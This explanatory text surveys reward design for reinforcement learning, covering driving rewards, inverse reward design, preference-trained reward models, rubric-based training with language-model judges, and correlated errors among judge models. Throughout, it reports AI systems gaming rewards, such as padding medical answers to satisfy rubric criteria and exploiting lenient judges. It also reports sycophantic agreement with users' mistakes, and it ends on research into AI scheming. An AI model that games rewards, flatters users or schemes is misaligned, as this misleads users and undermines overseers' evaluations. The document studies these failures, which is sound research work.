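Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them in detail. They judged that 13 of the 19 clearly rewarded a way of driving as well as its results. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, for example, and one penalised it for changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually part of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten had such reward terms, and none kept them separate from the real aim or discussed a guarantee like the one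 above.

Knox and colleagues then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could calculate the scores under nine of the rewards, and the trip with the crash scored higher under seven.

A reward of 10 points per kilometre with a 40-point penalty for crashing can favour crashing over staying parked. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, while a parked car earns none. The reward could therefore rise during training while the car learned to crash. With a 150-point penalty, the same crash earns −100 points, but a successful trip earns 100. A car that crashed halfway through every second trip, or once every 15 kilometres, would therefore earn the same as a parked car. Dividing the penalty by the points per kilometre gives the distance per crash above which driving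 earns more than parking. If the designers want the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 kilometres per crash, they need a penalty of 5 million points.

By this measure, even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, because a large one early in training may teach the car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

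Comparisons of this kind need somebody's preferences as the standard. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of outcomes, and warns that the measure may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

### Adjusting a reward until the behaviour looks right

Designers from eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had developed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had trained a car, watched what it did, and changed the terms or weights until they were satisfied. This process catches obvious failures, which may be why the papers contained no blatant loopholes such as circling. But it also means that good behaviour in the setting where the designers made their adjustments is weak evidence for the reward, because they would have kept adjusting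 until they saw it.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed this process directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Thirty people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the agent's four possible states (hungry or not, thirsty or not).

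The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether that policy also achieved the best true score. 83% of the rewards passed this check when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. A participant could therefore watch an agent do well in an easy layout and submit a reward that failed in a harder one.

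Most participants chose their numbers by ranking how good each state seemed. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers look sensible individually, but the algorithm maximises their sum over time. The best policy is therefore to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 points on most steps. If the agent leaves for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and start losing points. Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true score alone.

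A reward can also suit one learning method and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. When they changed one setting of the algorithm, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (Kendall's τ between 0.04 and 0.12).

They report that participants made this mistake too. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is lenient, because the discarded reward had to do better by only 20,000 steps without hunger out of a possible million, and someone who had discarded three rewards had nine chances to meet it. The failures in the harder layout are more convincing because the researchers compared each reward with the task itself.

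Language models can now adjust rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward as computer code, trains a simulated robot with it, and revises the code based on the results. Such rewards typically score far higher than human-written ones. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for robot arms doing jobs such as pressing buttons, but at only 0.36 for robots assisting patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

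In the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place. These earned comparable scores, so the problem was in the benchmark's reward and not just in how the robots had learned. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, although it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

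This was a small study, and "natural" meant that the robot did the task the way the rater expected. This expectation is also a belief about how to solve the task, and the two raters agreed less about naturalness than about success. A robot with a strange walk may still be useful. The force on the patient's arm is better evidence of a bad reward, because it would cause severe pain whatever the rater expected.

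### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that designers have tested in only one environment may say little about what they want elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) builds this into the system, by treating the written reward as evidence of a true reward that the designers have in mind. By Bayes' theorem,

P(true reward, given the written one) ∝ P(written reward, given the true one) × P(true reward)

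where ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate the middle term, the method needs a model of how designers choose. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, it assumes that they are likely to choose a reward that leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment.

Suppose designers train a delivery robot in summer, on a campus with paths and grass. They set a penalty of 1 point per metre of path and 3 per metre of grass. They never think about ice, so its penalty in the code is zero. In winter, an ordinary robot would take detours to travel on ice. Under inverse reward design, the robot calculates how likely the designers were to write this reward if the true penalty for ice were 0, 10 or 100. That probability is the same in all three cases, because there was no ice during training and the true penalty couldn't affect the robot's behaviour there. The likelihood ratio is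 1, so the zero is no evidence that ice is safe. The robot remains as uncertain about ice as before, and will avoid it if it plans cautiously.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in experiments this method reduced *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. The survey also describes systems that query the designer about uncertain states. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes another version, in which designers write a separate reward for each environment and the system combines these rewards into one estimate of what the designers want.

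The grid-world results partly support the method's assumption, since most of the rewards worked in the easy layout and many of those failed in the harder one. But 17% failed even in the easy layout, and a system that trusted those rewards there would draw the wrong conclusions. The method also needs a set of possible true rewards, and none of them can score ice differently from wet pavement if the robot's sensors cannot tell the two apart. The robot's caution can also be a drawback, because it may avoid a new footbridge for the same reason that it avoids ice.

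### Reward models learned from preferences

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. To train a language model, designers therefore often show people, called annotators, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model* to predict these choices. A common version gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

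so if A scores 1 point more than B, annotators should choose A 73% of the time. The language model then learns to give answers with higher scores.

The formula expresses a belief about how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies on whether designers can influence people to express their preferences the way such a formula assumes. If they can, the reward model may learn more accurately what people want. But a good fit between the formula and those people's choices would then be poor evidence that it describes how people choose without that influence.

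Some designers ask annotators to score attributes such as accuracy, clarity and politeness, and then combine the scores with weights. This makes it easier to see why one answer scored higher than another. But if admitting uncertainty isn't on the list, annotators who like an answer for that reason cannot record it, and may give the answer extra points for clarity instead. Rewards computed from written criteria have the same limitation.

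It helps to collect overall choices as well. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people say which mushroom they prefer and which features they prefer, in a foraging task where the reward depends on colour, shape and weight. If they consistently chose the same one of two mushrooms that matched on all three features, the designers would know that their list was missing something.

The answers shown to annotators, as well as the instructions they receive, affect what a preference dataset can reveal. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets. Annotators for two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's designers took answers from 21 language models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's designers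 told a single model to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice.

Movva and colleagues call the ways the answers differ *measurable preferences*, and the differences that predict people's choices *expressed preferences*. If both answers to every question take a secular view, the data can't show a preference for traditional values, however many people annotate the answers. The designers have ruled it out by choosing those answers, much as the first dropout team ruled out illness by choosing its features.

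### Explaining the choices with a fixed list

Researchers who try to explain annotators' choices face the same problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether those choices encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with their mistakes. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They used the language model Claude 2 to generate features that might matter, then merged similar ones into a list of about two dozen, including truthfulness, politeness, humour and agreement with the user's beliefs. Finally, they used GPT-4 to judge which answer in each pair had more of each feature.

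The researchers used a formula like the one above, but replaced the difference in scores with a weighted sum of the features:

α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weights α are estimated from the data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favored truthfulness.

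This analysis could have shown that annotators punish agreement, because the researchers treated positive and negative weights as equally likely beforehand. But it couldn't have revealed a preference missing from the list, such as a dislike of refusals or clarifying questions. Missing features can also distort the weights of the others through omitted-variable bias. A refusal rarely gives users what they want, so some of the apparent reward for agreement may really be a penalty for refusing.

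Sharma and colleagues tested for this kind of problem by hiding each listed feature in turn, and the overall pattern held. This makes their result more credible, but the test can't show what effect an unlisted feature would have. The list also predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model (72%). So the list left out little that would have improved prediction, although accurate prediction doesn't show which feature accounts for the choices.

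### Discovering the features

Movva and colleagues derived their features from the data instead of listing them in advance. For each pair of answers, they used a program to turn each answer into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They trained a small network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to reconstruct these differences from just 32 features, with only about four active for any pair. To interpret each feature, they gave a language model five pairs in which it was strong and had the model describe what they had in common. They then used another model to apply the description to 300 new pairs, and dropped the feature if the results didn't match the network's. For each remaining feature, they calculated how it changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

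| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with violent or illegal requests | −14 |

Sharma and colleagues' list had no feature for refusals or sustainability. The sustainability result also shows why a discovered feature still needs interpretation. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain why they marked down answers about sustainability. In the examples, those answers often didn't address the question. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and received advice about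 renting clothes or buying them second-hand. The annotators probably objected to the irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to give lower scores to answers about sustainability even when a user asks about it.

Movva and colleagues tested the importance of the refusal feature by reversing the annotators' choices in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where it was strongest, then training a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and performance on other tests did not measurably fall. This is better evidence than a correlation, because reversing those choices would have made little difference if the pairs had not affected what the model learned.

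Yet this method could hardly have discovered sycophancy. It looks only at the answers, but whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. It can find related features, such as a critical or optimistic tone, but not agreement itself. On HH-RLHF, its features achieved only 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance, compared with an average of 67% across five of the datasets. Adding information about how the question and answer relate improved prediction from the underlying numbers on HH-RLHF from an AUC of 0.647 to 0.674. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, where agreeing with a user's mistake is easiest to recognise. The absence of sycophancy from their features is therefore no evidence against Sharma and colleagues' findings.

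### Agreement that users deserve

A model that agrees with a user who is right isn't being sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues' formula has separate weights for agreement and truthfulness, but it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. It would need another term for the combination of agreement and truthfulness to tell the two cases apart.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) makes this distinction in three datasets, including HH-RLHF, by accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences in favour of validating answers often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Annotators seem to reward agreement, but part of what looked like a taste for flattery may have been approval of answers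 that were right to agree.

Another of Sharma and colleagues' experiments avoids this ambiguity, because the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it. The model scored the persuasive answer higher 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

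However, the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and used a similar reward model to pick the best one. Ordinary training data contain few false answers as persuasive as these. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how often annotators reward flattery, but it shows that a reward model can give a false answer the higher score when a system searches through enough answers for one that scores well.

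## Rubrics and the models that grade with them

Designers can write down what a good answer should contain instead of using a reward model to infer it from people's choices. They write a rubric for each question, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Training then shifts the model being trained towards answers that meet more of the criteria. Designers use this method for questions that have no answer key, such as requests for medical advice. One advantage is that anyone can read the criteria and object to them.

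The judge returns a verdict g for each criterion, which is 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. Criteria that describe good qualities have positive weights w, and criteria that describe faults have negative ones. A common formula is

reward = [Σ w × g (over good qualities) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (over faults)] / Σ |w| (over all criteria)

An answer with every good quality and no faults scores 1.

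Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever". The rubric gives 10 points for saying which signs mean that the baby needs emergency care, 5 for recommending fluids, 5 for explaining how to take a temperature, and −5 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children. Totals can range from −5 to 20, and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that only lists the emergency signs scores (10 + 5)/25 = 0.6. An answer that covers fluids and how to take a temperature but leaves out the emergency signs also scores (5 + 5 + 5)/25 = 0.6.

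The designers' beliefs enter this score through the criteria they list, the way they combine the verdicts and the judge they choose. They listed four criteria and left out others, such as whether a frightened parent can find the important sentence. They added up the verdicts, so advice about fluids can make up for missing emergency signs. And they trusted a particular judge to recognise a clear list of signs. As with the robot that could circle for points, a rising score is weak evidence for any of these beliefs. Researchers can learn more by changing one of these three choices, or by grading the trained model on *held-out criteria*, which were not used in its training.

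### A lenient judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's had to come from the judges.

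With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had stalled. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. Among the criteria that the weak judge had newly accepted since the previous check, the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise as the small one when they trained with the weak judge.

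These shares may exaggerate the trend, because a model that has stopped improving gets few genuine new credits, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the total. But results on a separate benchmark also suggest the trend is real. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, consists of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. On 1,000 of them, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

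The weak judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It gave credit when an answer met only some parts of a requirement, only implied what was required, or mentioned a related topic instead of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each check, they had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training score was still rising, so a team could use it to decide when to stop training. But it can't be used to find faults in the rubric, because it only measures how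 closely the model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes to satisfy the rubric.

### What the list leaves out

Even with the strong judge, the rubric was not a good guide to quality. On 500 medical questions, the panel of three models compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric.

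On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or other faults had only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of fault-checking criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A designer can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but can hardly list every way it might mislead.

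The researchers also chose the standards that the "rubric-free" judges applied. They instructed the judges to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable, but they are likely to make a judge mark down long answers. A separate count of factual claims did show more incorrect ones as training went on, but longer answers would contain more errors even if the proportion of incorrect claims stayed the same.

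The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench's questions. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it on 33% of HealthBench questions, compared with 70% of the original ones. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the model was trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases, and the rubric-free judges saw no rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain why those judges' ratings fell less. A more likely reason is that the answers lengthened less on these questions, by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly 3. Testing whether a different rubric would have prevented the damage requires training a model on one.

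### Is the adding up at fault?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ran such an experiment, training another small model, Qwen3-4B, on RubricHub's medical questions and grading it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation. Like the training rubrics, these mostly check for specific content. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that doctors agreed on for whole types of conversation. One such criterion is whether advice to seek emergency care is clear and not buried in other text.

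Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both, and doctors wrote both sets of criteria, so the difference came from what the criteria required. When one HealthBench user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria for that case, one of which requires that the emergency advice not be too wordy.

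The paper attributes the fall mainly to summing the points from each criterion. A criterion adds the same points however easy it is to meet, so a model can gain more from many easy criteria than from one hard decision. Before training the model, the authors checked this by editing its answers to 300 clinical questions and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing alone.

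They then trained models on the same questions with different rewards. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups, kept their wording, and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Their own method, ProRubric, also uses groups, but a language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and what would make an answer fail.

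| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Share of the 28.1-point loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | |
| Plain sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | None |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 4% |
| Plain sum plus one new criterion | 34.2 | 29% |
| Same wording, grouped | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 38% |
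| ProRubric | 36.8 | 38% |
| ProRubric plus the new criterion | 43.1 | 61% |

How the criteria are added up clearly matters, because grouping them recovered about a third of the loss (8.9 points) without changing their wording. But keeping the plain sum and adding one criterion, which asked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, recovered almost as much (8.2 points). These results therefore don't show that the adding up causes more of the loss than the list of criteria does. ProRubric and the new criterion together recovered 17.1 points, close to the 19.0 expected if their separate gains added up, so they seem to correct largely different faults.

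The authors can fairly reply that the new criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the appropriateness criteria, so its effect may be smaller on a test that its designers had not seen. The new criterion also had as much weight as an average group, so it would make up a fifth of the total for a question with four groups. But the version with one overall score is less clear evidence for their view than it looks, because a judge that gives an overall score can consider faults that nobody listed.

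Another comparison suggests that the trouble comes from long training against the rubric. RubricHub also publishes example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. A model trained to imitate these answers reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model. The rubric may be good enough to choose among a few answers, although the answers in this comparison also came from a different source.

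### Where the pattern does not hold

The same paper trained models for science, everyday dialogue and creative or practical writing. Two judges from different companies, neither of which saw a rubric, compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained on the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded the answers in every subject by four general criteria: answering the main request first, suiting the user, avoiding unnecessary material and being clear about uncertainty. The percentages below leave out ties and pairs where the judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places.

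| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change on the general criteria after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, training on the plain sum improved the answers by every measure. On dialogue tasks, both judges preferred the trained model, though it did somewhat worse on the general criteria. On science tasks, the judges flatly disagreed.

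DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on science answers also depended on the grading question. It preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 comparisons, but when it checked those winning answers for unnecessary material, it passed at most 1% of them, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. In comparisons of whole answers, completeness outweighed length for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for GPT-5.6-luna. No human readers took part, so we can't tell which grader's preferences would be closer to what a scientist wants.

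*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a partial explanation. In medicine, merely naming an item earned 32% as much reward as adding real but unrequested content. In dialogue it earned 13% as much, and in writing and science it earned no detectable reward. Science criteria often require a worked derivation, which a model can't provide by just mentioning a term. But science rubrics also had about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so four subjects aren't enough to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the number of criteria. The paper doesn't establish why writing improved.

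### Repairing the reward

Grouping changes how much an easy criterion is worth. Suppose the designers of the fever rubric combine emergency signs (10 points) and fluids (5 points) into one group worth 15, which an answer earns only by including both. If the model states the emergency signs in only 10% of its answers, learning to recommend fluids every time gains it an average of 1.5 points instead of 5. Once it always recommends fluids, stating the emergency signs as well is worth 15 points instead of 10. The disadvantage is that an answer with perfect emergency advice and no mention of fluids earns nothing for the group.

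ProRubric gives each group of criteria a *failure clause*, which names something that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For example, one RubricHub question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the original rubric's 32 criteria into four groups, and the group about possible causes gets no points if the answer offers only harmless explanations. In the editing experiment, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric but did not lower it under the plain sum. In training, however, removing the clauses lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs.

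Points still add up across groups, so the model can score higher by writing more. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and their appropriateness was still 17 points lower.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics unchanged but hid a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They hid the same criteria for all 16 answers so that their scores were comparable. A template that makes every answer look "well organised" therefore earns points only some of the time.

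On average, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers come out ahead, but it adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead comes from a single criterion. If each criterion has a chance f of being hidden, and an answer is ahead of its group's average by d points on a criterion, the variance of its total lead is f(1 − f) × Σd². When f is 0.5, the variance is 25 for an answer that is 10 points ahead on one criterion and 2.5 for an answer that is 1 point ahead on each of ten. Yang and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit one criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

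A stronger judge that was not used in training tracked quality. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% on science questions with dropout hiding half the criteria, and 50.4% without dropout. On medical questions the gain was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, when each has a 50% chance of being hidden, two of them are hidden together only a quarter of the time. Hiding such criteria as a block gave better results.

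Dropout can't add a missing criterion or correct the imbalance in a rubric with twenty criteria about content and one about style. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) worked on both problems in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They sorted the criteria for chat questions into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total score rose, scores for conciseness fell steadily. Their remedy measures how many standard deviations each answer is from the average for its question on each dimension, then weights the dimensions equally. On a test of chat answers, this method averaged 72.5 late in training, compared with 67.4 for the plain sum and 69.5 for the better dropout setting. In medicine, where the criteria were more evenly spread, it did about as well as dropout. Equal weighting is still a choice by the designer, because it treats style as no less important than safety.

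Xia and colleagues used a reward model trained on general preferences to recover dimensions missing from the rubric. They removed the part of its score that the rubric already predicted and counted the remainder as an extra dimension. Suppose the rubric has one dimension, and its scores correlate at 0.6 with the reward model's. With both scores measured in standard deviations from their averages, the remainder is (reward model score − 0.6 × rubric score)/0.8. An answer that scores 1 on the rubric and 1.4 on the reward model therefore has a remainder of 1.

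This version scored 79.6 on the chat test. The preference model alone scored 77.1, and adding its score to the rubric's without removing the overlap scored 78.1, so removing the overlap added only about 1.5 points. The researchers tested this version only on chat, and it can recover only the qualities that the preference model learned to reward.

Designers can also look for omissions in a rubric before training. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), a language model writes bad answers that satisfy the rubric, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The same model confirms the faults these answers expose and revises the rubric to fix them, so any fault it can't recognise is likely to remain.

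### Judges that share mistakes

A model that judges another may share its mistakes, much like the two dropout models built from the same table of pupils.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows how shared mistakes distort a judge's scores. Suppose a judge with no answer key would get 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right and marks other models' answers correct when they match its own. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses the rest. On the 20 questions both get wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average for pairs of models on one public leaderboard (chance would give 33%). The judge then counts 12 wrong answers as right and scores the weaker model at 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks those 10 wrong but accepts 6 shared errors, for a score of 86 instead of 90. Every judge the study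 tested on that leaderboard gave weaker models too much credit and stronger models too little. Weaker models from the judge's own company got even more undue credit.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are after allowing for their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

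The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to questions with known solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a much smaller model from its own family correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore does not rule out this bias. In a separate comparison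 of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. These findings are correlations, and the judges date from 2024.

Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right on 98% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

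Rubric training can produce the same distortion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also graded its medical models with Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the one used in training. Doubao-lite's grades made training on the plain sum look like a net improvement, with coverage up 17.7 points and appropriateness down 8.2. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades for the same models, coverage rose 5.5 points and appropriateness fell 28.1.

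### Checking judges against experts

Comparing a judge with people can reveal errors that all the models share. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Their score gives equal weight to recognising the criteria an answer meets and the criteria it fails, and 100 means perfect agreement. The three panel models scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

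By this measure, the strong judge was as good as the panel meant to check it, and the weak judge was only a few points behind. Some of the panel's agreement with the strong judge may therefore reflect shared habits rather than better judgement. But the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against these judges. A weak judge's worst errors might appear only after a model has learned to exploit them.

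OpenAI had run a similar check on HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1. Doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on whether answers met the 34 criteria now used to measure appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the doctors' verdicts and the average doctor scored 0.65, on the same kind of scale, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. The paper repeats the check with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.62. It matched the doctors on emergency referrals but did worse on whether an answer was suitably detailed or simple, scoring 0.45 to their 0.57.

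GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a doctor in applying these criteria, though the doctors' own score of 0.65 reflects frequent disagreement among them. The check doesn't test whether the criteria cover everything that matters in medical advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower, so the exact size of the fall in appropriateness is somewhat uncertain, but GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order.

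### Ape language and AI scheming

People can also see what they expect in a system's behaviour, especially when they have no written criteria. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this has happened in research on *scheming*, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

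Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which observers took as a new phrase for an unfamiliar animal. But she may have been naming the water and then the bird separately. Researchers at the time collected striking moments like this one without working out how often they would occur by chance.

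The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and analysed the signs statistically. The videos showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the signs they expected. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. A chimpanzee that had learned only to keep signing until food arrived could have produced it. The trainers would probably have seen language whether or not Nim had any.

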